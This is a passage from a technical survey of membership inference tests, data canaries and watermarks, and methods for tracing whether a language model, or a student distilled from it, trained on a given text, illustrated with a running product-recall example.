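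*OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) covers later stages of training and larger models. Its targets are OLMo 2 models, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes their training data. The researchers chose texts inside and outside the training data with similar wording and, where possible, similar quality and dates. They discarded any text from outside that shared 20% or more of its 13-word sequences with the training data. A word-counting classifier then scored within 0.02 of chance on every type of text.

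They ran 18 tests on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by both the old zlib test and a newer test trained on labelled examples. Much of that came from collections of mathematics problems, on which the better tests averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, because one of the mathematics collections was easier to detect than web pages that occurred six times as often in the data. AUCs rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then hardly changed, so there is little sign that larger models alone would make the tests reliable.

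Shi and colleagues then kept the same non-members but chose members at random, without matching them. This changed AUCs by up to 0.42. On one collection of mathematics web pages, the mismatch raised a loss-based test's score by 0.29 and lowered the zlib test's score by 0.31. A mismatch can therefore hide a real effect as well as create a false one, so a tester can't correct for it by assuming that published scores are too high.

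Most of these tests don't use reference models, so their failures could be due to weak methods. Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models on subsets of a web corpus and attacked them with LiRA, which does use reference models. For models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters that trained once on a normal amount of data, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. A small model reached 0.74 when it trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.62 when it trained once on all of it. The higher scores show that single texts do leave a trace. But the researchers knew what pool each training set came from, and an outsider testing a commercial model wouldn't.

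Banaei and colleagues had the closest thing to a perfect reference model. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pre-fine-tuning training, with the same data in the same order except at 0.2% of the positions. In those positions they inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They used the original model as the reference.

Inserting a previously unseen document into the training data once made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but the AUC was only 0.77 because the effect varied widely between documents. The AUC also depended on the reference model. It was 0.75 with a model trained on the original data in a different order, but only 0.60 with the published model from just before this stage. Without any reference, the best test reached 0.57.

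When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of document, they detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detection rate for papers rose to about 79% when the data contained eight copies, although that estimate comes from only about 100 pairs. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left 89% of the average effect in place, so a developer can't count on these stages to hide that a document was in the training data. The experiment used a single small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

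### Near-copies and machine-written text

A model can also respond to a text as if it had trained on it when it actually trained on a very similar one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested this with news articles that several outlets had published in slightly different versions. They fine-tuned many copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, some on a given article, some on other versions of it, and some on neither. They then set a LiRA threshold that should give a 1% false-positive rate when no version is in the data. When a model had trained only on other versions, the test flagged the absent article 99.7% of the time.

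Even when near-duplicates were removed before training, the less similar versions that remained still caused false positives in at least 92% of cases. Paraphrases with different wording caused them in only 10% of cases, though the intended rate was 5%. In the recall example, if developers had trained a model on the news report B, which repeats the company's statement A, a test on A could easily come out positive. That result would be good evidence that the model had trained on A or a close copy, but wouldn't show which. This may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the wording reached the model, but not for one who claims that the developer took A from the company's website.

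These tests can also mistake machine-written text for training data. In *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025) compared real training texts for GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, with Wikipedia articles it had not trained on. A loss test had an AUC of 0.66. When they replaced the unseen articles with continuations written by a Llama 3.1 model, the AUC fell to 0.20, which means the test usually rated the machine-written text as more likely to be training data than the real training texts.

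In tests on Wikipedia, the loss test, Min-K% and Min-K%++ all mistook machine-written text for training data, whichever of five models had written it. On GPT-3.5's text, the loss test had an AUC of 0.39, where 0.5 is chance. Language models write by choosing likely tokens, and other language models tend to assign those tokens high probability too, so the text has a low loss even for a model that wasn't trained on it. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) argues that many membership tests and many detectors of machine-written text have the same general form. It also found that a method designed to detect machine-written text was better than leading membership tests at identifying training data.

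Some tests, however, kept an AUC above 0.5 on scientific papers, and the zlib test did so throughout. Naseh and Mireshghallah regard the zlib test as more robust, but its AUC on Wikipedia rose from 0.62 with human-written non-members to 0.96 with text from Llama 2. It may therefore also be affected by machine authorship, but in the opposite direction.

In the recall example, a teacher model wrote all 1,000 pairs. A loss test would probably flag these pairs as training data even if the developers had never trained the student on them, so a fair test has to compare them with unused pairs from the same teacher.

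### The argument that membership tests can't prove training

Zhang and colleagues argue that neither current nor future tests can solve these problems in general for commercial models. Evidence that a model was trained on a text is convincing only if the test is known to have a low false-positive rate, which is how often it would flag models trained on the same data without that text. An outsider can't measure this rate because they don't know the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

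Measuring the false-positive rate on other texts, even similar ones, doesn't establish the rate for a particular text. Suppose that half of all models trained without a particular article give it a low loss, but every model gives a high loss to other unseen articles. A tester with one model and 1,000 of those other articles would measure a false-positive rate of zero, although the true rate for the particular article is 50%.

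Testers can reduce differences in date by comparing texts from just before and just after the end of data collection. But this method covers only texts from a short period, and the official end date may be wrong. A developer might also have collected news articles a year before that date, in which case none of the suspected articles from the final month would be in the training data.

Another proposed test compares the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to its unpublished drafts. But the final version may differ in quality from the drafts, and publication changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". Even a model trained on none of her books would assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because it would have learned the name from reviews,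 fan sites and encyclopedias. Measuring the false-positive rate properly would require replacing the name everywhere on the web and retraining the model.

They accept three kinds of evidence instead. Two of them, random canaries and watermarks, require preparation before the text is published. The third is getting the model to reproduce a long passage of the text. If all plausible continuations are about equally likely, the chance that a model not trained on the text would produce the passage is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. This chance is tiny for a long, unpredictable passage, but not for "5 6 7 8" after "1 2 3 4" or for a passage that the prompt already contains. Reproduction works only for texts that the model has memorised, and the model could have learned the passage from a copy on another site.

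The argument is strong when an outsider tests a closed model, but weaker when someone can repeat the training. Banaei and colleagues repeated one stage of an open model's training, and the developer of a closed model could in principle do the same. Their result also shows that knowing the false-positive rate isn't enough, because the test missed most individual documents even with an almost ideal comparison.

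### Testing many texts at once

Dataset inference, proposed by Maini and colleagues in 2021 and adapted to language models in 2024, tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection, such as an author's blog. Weak evidence from each text can add up to clear evidence across the collection. The tester computes several membership scores for the suspected texts and for a held-out set of similar texts known to be absent from the training data. A simple model combines the scores, and a statistical test checks whether the suspected texts look more like training data, on average, than the held-out texts.

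In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training at a significance level of 5%. With the published earlier model as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs. Both figures depend on held-out documents that match the suspected ones. Training on some scientific papers also raised the probability the model assigned to other papers, and this side effect was larger than the effect of including a given paper. When the researchers compared Stack Exchange posts with 13 papers they had never inserted, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Adding more papers wouldn't help, because the difference between the two types of document doesn't average out.

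Similar texts by the same author may not match closely enough either. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (ICML 2025), Zhao, Maini and colleagues shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a model on 450 of them. They then ran dataset inference on posts the model had not trained on, using other unused posts as the held-out set. All five versions of the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the tested posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post has its own subject and vocabulary, so even a random split leaves small differences between the two groups.

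Their solution is to have a language model write the held-out set:

1. Cut the author's texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and shuffle them.
2. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, on some of the passages.
3. Give the generator the beginning of each remaining passage and let it write the rest. Each real ending now has a synthetic counterpart.
4. Train one classifier to tell real endings from synthetic ones using only the text. Train another that also receives the target model's membership scores.
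5. Test whether the classifier with the extra scores does significantly better. If it does, conclude that the target trained on the author's texts.

Comparing the two classifiers is meant to separate the effect of membership from the differences between human and machine writing. But the target model's scores can also indicate machine authorship, which could improve the second classifier's accuracy even if the target model had never trained on the author's work. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues don't let a low loss count as evidence that an ending is synthetic.

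The method gave the right answer for the blog, with a p-value of 0.01 for posts in the training data and 0.13 for other posts. In tests on a model with a billion parameters, it also correctly identified members and non-members in all 16 parts of the Pile, a large public training corpus. Some results were close, however, with several p-values for non-members between 0.06 and 0.09 in the table, although Zhao and colleagues write that all of them were above 0.1.

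This improves on ordinary dataset inference, which failed on the same blog. It doesn't fully answer Zhang and colleagues, because even with no false positives on 17 collections of non-members, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 16%. The real endings may also be quoted or copied elsewhere on the web, while the synthetic ones are not. A model trained only on other people's quotations from the blog could therefore predict the real endings better, and the test would give a positive result even though the model never trained on the blog itself.

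## Marking data so that its later use can be detected

Tests on unmarked data are weak mainly because an outsider doesn't know how a model would treat a text it had never trained on. Data owners can avoid this problem by adding a randomly chosen mark before they publish. They can then calculate, from the odds of that choice, how often a model that never saw the mark would appear to recognise it.

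### What a random draw guarantees

Suppose the company in the recall example generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the web page that contains its statement. Text inserted so that its later use can be detected is called a canary. The company later computes a suspected model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the model never trained on the published string, nothing distinguishes that string from the other 999, so it has a 1% chance of being among the ten with the lowest loss.

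Zhang and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Take any model that the draw did not affect. It ranks the candidates in some order, and at most ten of them can be in the top ten. A uniform draw picks one of those ten with a probability of at most 10/1,000. This is true of every such model, so it doesn't matter which one the developer trained. For $N$ candidates and a cut-off at rank $k$,

$$P(\text{rank} \le k \mid \text{model never trained on the canary}) \le \frac{k}{N}.$$

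Some candidates may be easier to predict than others. That would spoil a test on unmarked data, but here each candidate, easy or hard, is equally likely to be drawn. The tester also doesn't need to know the rest of the training data or train other models.

The proof requires the draw to be uniform and to affect the model only through training on the canary. A name like Harry Potter would break the second condition, because a model can learn it from other sites. Hidden gibberish is much less likely to spread, although a site that copies the whole page may copy the canary too. A low rank is therefore evidence that the model trained on the page or a copy of it.

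### The procedure

1. **Draw.** List the candidates and let a random number generator pick one. Deposit the list, the choice and the planned test with someone who can later confirm the date, so that nobody can accuse the owner of choosing the canary after seeing the model's results.
2. **Insert.** Add the canary to the documents before publishing them, and spread it over as many documents as possible.
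3. **Keep the unused candidates secret.** If they appear online, a model may train on them too, and they no longer show how it treats an unseen candidate.
4. **Rank.** Compute the model's loss on every candidate in the same way. Resolve ties against the published one. If there are too many candidates to test, compare it with a random sample of the others.
5. **Report.** Give the rank, the number of candidates, and every model and canary tested. An owner who draws separate canaries for 20 collections and looks for a top-ten rank in each has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm.

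First place among 1,000 candidates gives a p-value of 0.001, the lowest this test can produce. Researchers often report a z-score instead, the number of standard deviations between the loss on the published mark and the average loss on the unused ones. A negative score means the model predicts the published mark better than the unused ones on average. If the losses follow a bell curve, a z-score of −5 corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. But 1,000 candidates are too few to confirm that the losses follow the curve that far from the average, so a careful report also gives the rank.

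### Random strings, lookalike characters and traps

*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) applied this procedure to two kinds of mark. The first was a random string at the end of each document. The second replaced some letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same on screen but reach the model as different tokens. In the stronger version of the second mark, a random draw decides which letters to replace in each word.

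In small models trained on 100 million tokens, marking more than about 200 documents improved detection only slightly. Using longer strings continued to improve it, because the average loss on a long string varies less from one candidate to the next. Unlike the strings, the lookalike characters weakened each other as marks when several owners used them independently, because the training data then contained most of the possible altered spellings.

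The researchers tested whether random strings would work as marks in a large model by looking for such strings already in its data. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, had trained on Stack Exchange posts, which often contain hashes that look like random characters. Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times in the data were reliably detectable, and one of the longest kind was detectable after only 12 occurrences. Two others of that kind were hard to detect despite many occurrences, because all the copies of each were in a single document. An owner should therefore spread a mark across documents.

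Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, had less success using text written by a model as marks. They inserted these "traps", named after the fictitious streets that mapmakers use to catch copyists, into books used to train CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Traps of 100 tokens, repeated 1,000 times in a book, were detectable with an AUC of 0.75. With 100 repetitions the AUC was 0.64, and for traps of 25 tokens, detection was barely better than guessing even with 1,000 repetitions. CroissantLLM is far smaller than BLOOM and was trained on about nine times as much data, which probably explains much of the difference in detection.

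The average book had 98,000 tokens, so 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap would double its length. This is only practical if readers can't see the copies. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler picks up a trap from an invisible part of a page. But developers use filters to remove duplicate passages, and these may remove a repeated mark.

### Invented facts

Data can be marked with a made-up fact, which can be repeated in different words. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dish called Heritage Pie. They drew its country of origin and three ingredients at random from lists of plausible options, and got Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. They then had a language model write many different documents about the pie. To test whether a model had been trained on these documents, they compared its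 loss on the combination they had drawn with its loss on 1,000 random alternatives, such as a Heritage Pie from France with turkey.

For a model with 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, 256 such documents were enough for a significant result at the 5% level. Facts with more attributes were easier to detect. Varying the writing style weakened the signal slightly, as did enlarging the corpus without adding marked documents.

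Because their wording varied, the documents about the pie all passed a standard filter for exact duplicates, which removed about half of the copies of a repeated 100-token text. The filter also missed random ten-character strings, which were too short to trigger it. Developers can remove marks deliberately, so a negative result is weak evidence that they did not use the data.

To test whether the mark survives later training, Cui and colleagues continued training OLMo-7B on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.4 before fine-tuning and −4.6 after one round of fine-tuning on trivia questions, so most of the signal remained. This is encouraging, but the documents about the pie came at the very end of pretraining, and commercial models are fine-tuned for much longer.

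An advantage of invented facts over random strings is that a tester can ask the model about them. This doesn't require token probabilities, so the method also works on a chatbot that returns only text. The fine-tuned model gave the right attribute in 76.5% of its answers. The uniform draw keeps this test valid too, even if a model never trained on text about the pie favours some countries.

The disadvantage is that the owner publishes something false. This does little harm when the text describes a made-up pie, but a regulator could hardly publish a made-up product recall. Cui and colleagues reply that visitors never see the hidden text, and that only unauthorised scrapers suffer. This seems too optimistic, because the hidden text can also be read by a search engine, an assistant that retrieves the page, or a developer who has paid for a licence.

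### Chosen paraphrases

In December 2025, *Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) introduced SPECTRA, a method that avoids both gibberish and false statements. A large model writes ten paraphrases of each document, and the owner publishes one of them in place of the original. To choose it, SPECTRA computes Min-K%++, the membership score described in the previous section, using a separate scoring model that has never seen the text. It favours paraphrases that score about the same as the original.

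To test a suspected model, the owner scores each published paraphrase and its unpublished original with both that model and the scoring model. For each model, the owner divides the paraphrase's score by the original's, then checks whether the ratios differ between the models. Training on the paraphrase should change its score more than the original's.

Shetty and colleagues continued training a 410-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens that included their paraphrases. They write that each of their four datasets made up less than 0.001% of the corpus, but their token counts give shares between 0.001% and 0.003%. These shares are still very small, and each paraphrase was a separate short text rather than one of hundreds of copies. The p-values for the four datasets ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰. About 100 to 150 documents were enough to bring the p-value below their threshold of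 10⁻⁴.

The model that had not trained on the paraphrases had p-values of 0.59, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.003. In a valid test, each p-value would have a 5% chance of falling below 0.05, so three of the four would do so about once in 2,000 attempts if the datasets are independent. The strict threshold prevented false accusations here, but the p-values don't have their usual meaning.

The reason is that SPECTRA's test doesn't rest on a random draw. It assumes that the scoring model and an untrained suspect would respond to paraphrasing in the same way, and two different models may not. An owner could instead rank the published paraphrase against the unpublished ones on the suspected model itself. STAMP, an earlier method, makes this kind of comparison with private rephrasings. If the owner picks the public version at random, the proof for canaries applies. But in Shetty and colleagues' experiments,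 STAMP was much weaker, with p-values between 0.0007 and 0.17 for data the model had trained on.

Paraphrasing also changes an author's wording, which a news agency might accept but a poet probably wouldn't. Four evaluators gave the paraphrases average ratings above 4 out of 5 for meaning, structure and tone. Structure scored lowest, particularly for online discussions, where the paraphrasing model sometimes lost the form of a conversation.

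| Mark | Amount that was detectable | Filtering and later training | Effect on readers and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Wei and colleagues) | About 90 copies in 341 billion tokens, under 0.00001% | Short strings pass duplicate filters; effect of fine-tuning left open | Gibberish, so the owner has to hide it |
| Lookalike characters (Wei and colleagues) | 256 documents in 100 million tokens | Effect of fine-tuning left open | Invisible, but may disrupt text search |
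| Traps (Meeus and colleagues) | 1,000 copies of 100 tokens; all books with traps made up under 0.04% of training | At risk from filters that remove repeated passages | Unreadable unless hidden |
| Invented facts (Cui and colleagues) | 256 documents, under 0.1% of 100 million tokens | Pass duplicate filters; survived brief fine-tuning | False statements in the data |
| Chosen paraphrases (Shetty and colleagues) | 100 to 150 documents from datasets making up 0.001% to 0.003% of 5 billion tokens | Few repeated passages for a duplicate filter to find | Altered wording |

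The amounts are not directly comparable because the models, corpora and thresholds differ. All the controlled experiments used small models or added the marks late in training. Only the BLOOM result comes from the full pretraining of a very large model, and the researchers did not choose where the strings appeared.

### Watermarks in model-written text

When a model writes the text, its choice of words can carry the mark. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) uses a scheme in which software selects a quarter of the vocabulary as "favoured" and raises the probability of those tokens. The selection depends on a secret key and the two previous tokens, so the favoured quarter changes as the text proceeds. Unmarked text should contain about 25% favoured tokens and marked text contains more, but only someone with the key can count them.

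A student trained on marked text learns a slight preference for the same tokens after the same token pairs. The marked text is called radioactive because it leaves a detectable trace in the student. If the teacher in the recall example had marked its 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, the teacher's owner could test whether the student was trained on them.

Suppose the tester scores 10,000 of the student's tokens and finds 2,650 favoured ones. Without training on marked text, the expected number is 2,500, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} = 43.3$. Therefore

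$$z = \frac{2{,}650 - 2{,}500}{43.3} = 3.46,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003. The student chose favoured tokens 26.5% of the time instead of 25%. At the same rate, 1,000 tokens would give a z-score of only 1.10, which is unremarkable, so testers often score hundreds of thousands of tokens.

This calculation treats every token as independent, but the key always classifies the same three tokens the same way. Suppose a student that never saw marked text writes one three-token phrase 200 times, and the phrase's last token is favoured by chance. The other 9,800 tokens contain 2,450 favoured ones, exactly the quarter expected by chance. The total is again 2,650 and the z-score 3.46, although the student has learned nothing from the teacher. If the tester counts the phrase only once, 2,451 of 9,801 tokens are favoured and the z-score is almost zero.

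Testers often prompt the student with marked text, because the trace is strongest after pairs of tokens from its training data. The student can then copy favoured tokens from the prompt. To avoid counting these copies, Sander and colleagues also skip any pair that has already appeared in the marked text in the model's context. When they removed repeated phrases but did not skip these pairs, models that had never trained on marked text had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in tests on generated text. With both rules, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from a valid test.

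Even careful removal may not be enough, because some phrases are more common than others and a key may happen to favour the common ones. Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, handle this by trying 50 keys on unmarked text and keeping one that gives well-behaved p-values. Their paper extends watermarking to human-written text by having a model rephrase it. This works well for books and encyclopedia articles but poorly for computer code, where rewording can break the program.

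### From the 2024 result to TextSeal

In the 2024 experiments, a Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and the researchers fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was marked, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵. This test required the fine-tuned model's next-token predictions but not its training texts. When the tester had only the model's written answers, at least 10% of the data had to be marked.

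A tester who had the training texts could detect a 1% share of marked data in either case. Further fine-tuning on human-written text weakened the signal but did not remove it. In one test with 10% marked data, the p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

The strength of the trace also depends on how many previous tokens determine the favoured set. With one previous token the trace was very strong, while with four it almost disappeared, because few four-token sequences recur often enough in the training data for the student to learn what follows them. For the same reason, the trace was weaker when a student fine-tuned on marked English text wrote in other languages, which share few phrases with the training data.

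*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of watermark, in which the key and the three previous tokens give every candidate token $v$ a random-looking number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the highest value of $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for it. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and their numbers are 0.9 and 0.6, the values are 0.81 and 0.36, so the software picks the first. Averaged over possible keys, each token is chosen exactly as often as the model's probabilities require, but the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers, and someone with the key can check for this.

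With a single key, the same prompt would always produce the same answer. TextSeal switches at random between two keys to restore some variety. Readers compared marked and unmarked answers to 6,000 questions in five languages. They preferred the marked answer in 643 cases and the unmarked one in 620, and the rest were ties. On programming tests the marked model scored about two points lower, mostly because it left out lines that import standard components.

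To test radioactivity, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student model on 2,352 solutions to math problems that a larger model had written with the TextSeal watermark. They then fed the same solutions to the student and checked which token it predicted at each position. The p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰.

This result is far more extreme than the 2024 one, but the conditions were also much easier, because all the fine-tuning data carried the mark and the tester had both the training texts and the student's predictions. It shows that the mark passes from teacher to student, but not how small a share of marked data would be detectable. The exponent also means little by itself, because no experiment could confirm a rate of 1 in 10¹¹⁰. Checks on a million unmarked passages supported the ordinary text detector's p-values down to about 1 in 10,000.

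A radioactivity test identifies the watermark key, so in the recall example a positive result would show that the student had trained on the teacher's text. It wouldn't show which of the teacher's documents stated the figure of 12,000, or whether the student had learned the figure from them. A canary in the company's original page would reach the student only if it survived the agent's summary and the teacher's rewriting.

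### Training a model to name the dataset

Developers who control the training can also teach a model to label its own answers. *DebugLM* gives each dataset a tag, which is a new token in the model's vocabulary. The model learns every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ in two forms. One is ordinary training. In the other, a debug marker $d$ comes before the prompt and the tag $z_s$ of dataset $s$ comes after the response. Training minimises the combined loss

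$$L(y \mid x) + \beta\, L(y, z_s \mid d, x),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the second form. Afterwards, a developer who adds the marker to a prompt gets the response followed by a tag.

The researchers tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on four datasets, which covered fictitious authors, medical questions, common misconceptions and harmful requests. Then they applied reinforcement learning with a fifth dataset of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. On new questions from these five datasets, the models named the right dataset about 96% of the time on average.

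Such a tag probably doesn't show which data influenced a response. A separate classifier with only 1 billion parameters, trained to sort responses by dataset, was right 98% to 99% of the time, slightly more often than DebugLM. The classifier had no information about how the larger model produced a response, so it could only recognise topic and style. Recognising these is therefore enough to explain DebugLM's accuracy. The training objective is another reason for doubt, because it rewards the model for naming the dataset that an example came from, whether or not that dataset changed the answer.

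The researchers tried to rule this out by turning two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions and telling the models to answer with a single letter. DebugLM still named the right dataset in most cases, while methods that matched the response against the training data did much worse. This is good evidence that the model doesn't rely on the style of its response. But the questions were still about the same topics, and DebugLM could read them, while the other methods had little more than one letter to match.

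Two further tests have the same limitation. DebugLM performed well with 199 tags for the fictitious authors, and it was right every time on reworded questions about them. Style alone can't explain these results, because the model must have learned which tag belongs to which author. But an author's name in the question is enough to retrieve the tag, as in an index.

A better test would use questions that the model could already answer before fine-tuning. If it still tagged its answers to medical questions with the medical dataset, the tag would indicate the topic rather than the source. Another test would be to remove a dataset, retrain the model and check whether the answers tagged with that dataset change.

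The extra training also changes the model. One of the two models scored 85% on the five tasks with DebugLM and 53% with ordinary training, perhaps because DebugLM showed it each example in several forms. Its tags may therefore be a poor guide to a version trained without them. In the recall example, a student trained this way might put the tag for the teacher's pairs after every answer about a recall, including one it had learned in pretraining. The developers could still use the tag to decide which dataset to leave out first when they retrain.

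## Following a source through synthetic data into a second model

An investigator can use a tag or watermark to trace the student back to the teacher's pairs, but not to the company's statement that the pairs were based on. Any evidence of that statement in the student had to survive two rewrites and a training run.

### What each step can lose

Information theory limits how much evidence can survive. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures, in bits, how much $Y$ reveals about $X$. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ form a chain, in which the step that produces $Z$ has access to $Y$ but not to $X$. The data processing inequality then states that

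$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

A step can lose information about the source but can't add any. If $X$ is whether the agent retrieved document A, the student's weights contain no more information about $X$ than the pairs do, and the pairs contain no more than the summary.

Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of summaries written with A and in 10% of those written without it. The teacher uses the phrase 80% of the time if the summary contains it and 20% of the time otherwise. The phrase then appears in 74% of the teacher's texts when the agent had A and in 26% when it didn't. The gap has shrunk from 80 percentage points to 48, and another step of the same kind would reduce it to 29.

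*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) applies the inequality to distillation. If a student learns only from its teacher's outputs, no membership test on the student can beat the best possible test on the teacher. A particular test may still do better on the student than on the teacher, because training can make the remaining evidence easier to find.

The inequality limits only what someone can learn from later stages alone, such as the student. It doesn't apply to a tracer who has the agent's log. The log copies each step's input before the next step can discard anything, so the tracer can read directly that the agent retrieved A.

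The chain also breaks if the teacher had already trained on the company's statement. The teacher could then write 12,000 even if the summary left the figure out, and the pairs could reveal more about A than the summary does. Deleting A from the agent's search results and rerunning the pipeline would remove only the path through the summary. To check for the path through the teacher's training, a tracer can give the teacher a summary without the figure and see whether 12,000 still appears in the pairs.

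### Influence through sampled text

Influence functions can estimate how each pair affected the student's answer, and how each training document affected the teacher's probabilities. The chain rule, which connects pretraining to fine-tuning in multi-stage influence, can't directly connect these two estimates, because the teacher affects the student through generated text, which doesn't change smoothly.

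Suppose the teacher draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "12,000" if it is below 0.7 and "21,000" otherwise. A document that raises this threshold to 0.701 changes the text only if the number falls between 0.7 and 0.701. For almost every draw, the derivative of the text is zero, and at the jump it doesn't exist. The chain rule would therefore give every document an influence of zero.

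The average over many draws does change smoothly. If $\theta$ are the teacher's weights, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that it writes text $x$, and $f(x)$ is any number that depends on the text, then

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

This is the score-function identity, which *GRACE* (2025) credits to Williams (1992). It holds because the average is the sum of $p_\theta(x)f(x)$ over all texts, only $p_\theta$ depends on the weights, and the gradient of $p_\theta$ equals $p_\theta$ times the gradient of its logarithm. In the example, let $f$ be 1 for "12,000" and 0 for "21,000", and differentiate with respect to the threshold. The right-hand side is 0.7 × 1/0.7 = 1, which is correct because the average of $f$ is the threshold itself. But each draw gives an estimate of either 1.43 or 0, so a tracer needs many draws. Subtracting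 a constant from $f$ reduces this noise without changing the average of the estimates.

For a whole pipeline, $f$ would be something like the student's probability of answering 12,000 after training on all 1,000 pairs. Each draw would then require a new set of pairs and a newly trained student. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, avoid this by giving each synthetic text $x_i$ its own reward $r_i$. The reward is the rate at which the result changes with that text's weight in the student's training, which they compute as MAGIC does. The gradient is then approximately

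$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_i)\Big].$$

They prove that the error is at most of order $\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}$, where $\eta$ is the student's learning rate, $B$ its batch size and $T$ its number of training steps. The approximation is therefore best when training changes the student only a little.

In the experiments, a Llama model learned to rephrase Wikipedia articles so that training GPT-2 on the results wrote a QR code into part of GPT-2's weights. A simpler pattern, the number 67, came out perfectly only with rewards computed over 96 training steps using the Adam optimiser. With plain gradient descent and a single step, the rewards reduce to gradient similarity, and the method failed. Gradient similarity would probably also be a poor choice for the student's half of a trace. The proof covers only plain gradient descent, so it doesn't apply to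 the Adam version that worked.

To trace a given training document this way, a tracer would multiply the gradient by the change in the teacher's weights that an influence function predicts for that document. For a summary in the teacher's prompt, the tracer could compute the probability of each pair with and without the summary, and use the ratio as the pair's weight in the student's training. (The proof relies on ratios of this kind.) Reweighting the existing pairs would miss any new ones that the teacher would have written without the summary.

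Thrush and colleagues use the identity to train a generator, and so does *Optimsyn* (2026), which rewards a model for writing rubrics that lead to useful synthetic data. Successfully training a generator doesn't show that the same estimates can trace a student's answer back to a document. An end-to-end test would be to predict the effect of removing a document, then remove it, regenerate the synthetic data, retrain the student and compare the actual effect with the prediction.

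### Traces of training data in synthetic text

Experiments with canaries show how much evidence reaches the synthetic text. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) took a dataset of film review excerpts or news articles and added each of 1,000 canaries to it with a probability of one half. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on this data, then had it write a synthetic dataset of the same size. The tester saw only the synthetic text and had to work out which canaries the model had trained on.

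The best test estimated how likely each canary was from counts of word pairs in the synthetic text. Following RMIA, it then compared this estimate with ones calculated the same way for four reference models. With 12 copies of each canary in the data, the test reached AUCs of 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news. Canaries taken from the real datasets reached 0.74 and 0.68. A test using the model's own token probabilities scored at least 0.91. A canary had to occur 8 to 16 times more often for the synthetic text to expose it as clearly as the model did.

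The evidence was a small increase in shared word pairs, not copied passages. A canary of 50 words contains 49 word pairs. On average, 29.6 of them appeared somewhere in the synthetic data if the model had trained on the canary, compared with 28.0 if it hadn't. For eight-word sequences, the average was 0.1 in both cases. Searching the synthetic text for passages from the source would therefore find nothing, although a statistical test could still detect the source's influence.

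As the researchers made the canaries less predictable, the canaries became easier to detect in the model but harder to detect in its synthetic text, where the tests fell towards chance. The model had memorised the odd sequences but rarely produced anything like them when asked for an ordinary film review. Canaries that began normally and ended strangely worked somewhat better. On film reviews, the AUC was 0.76 for canaries that began with 30 ordinary words, 0.67 for those that began with none, and 0.74 for entirely ordinary text. Even then, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test found only 7% of the canaries.

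These results are also close to a best case, because the reference models had trained on the same private data apart from the canaries. If the company in the recall example wants a mark that survives the agent and the teacher, a random string is a poor choice. An invented fact in ordinary prose would probably have a better chance, provided that the agent included it in its summary.

### Membership tests on students

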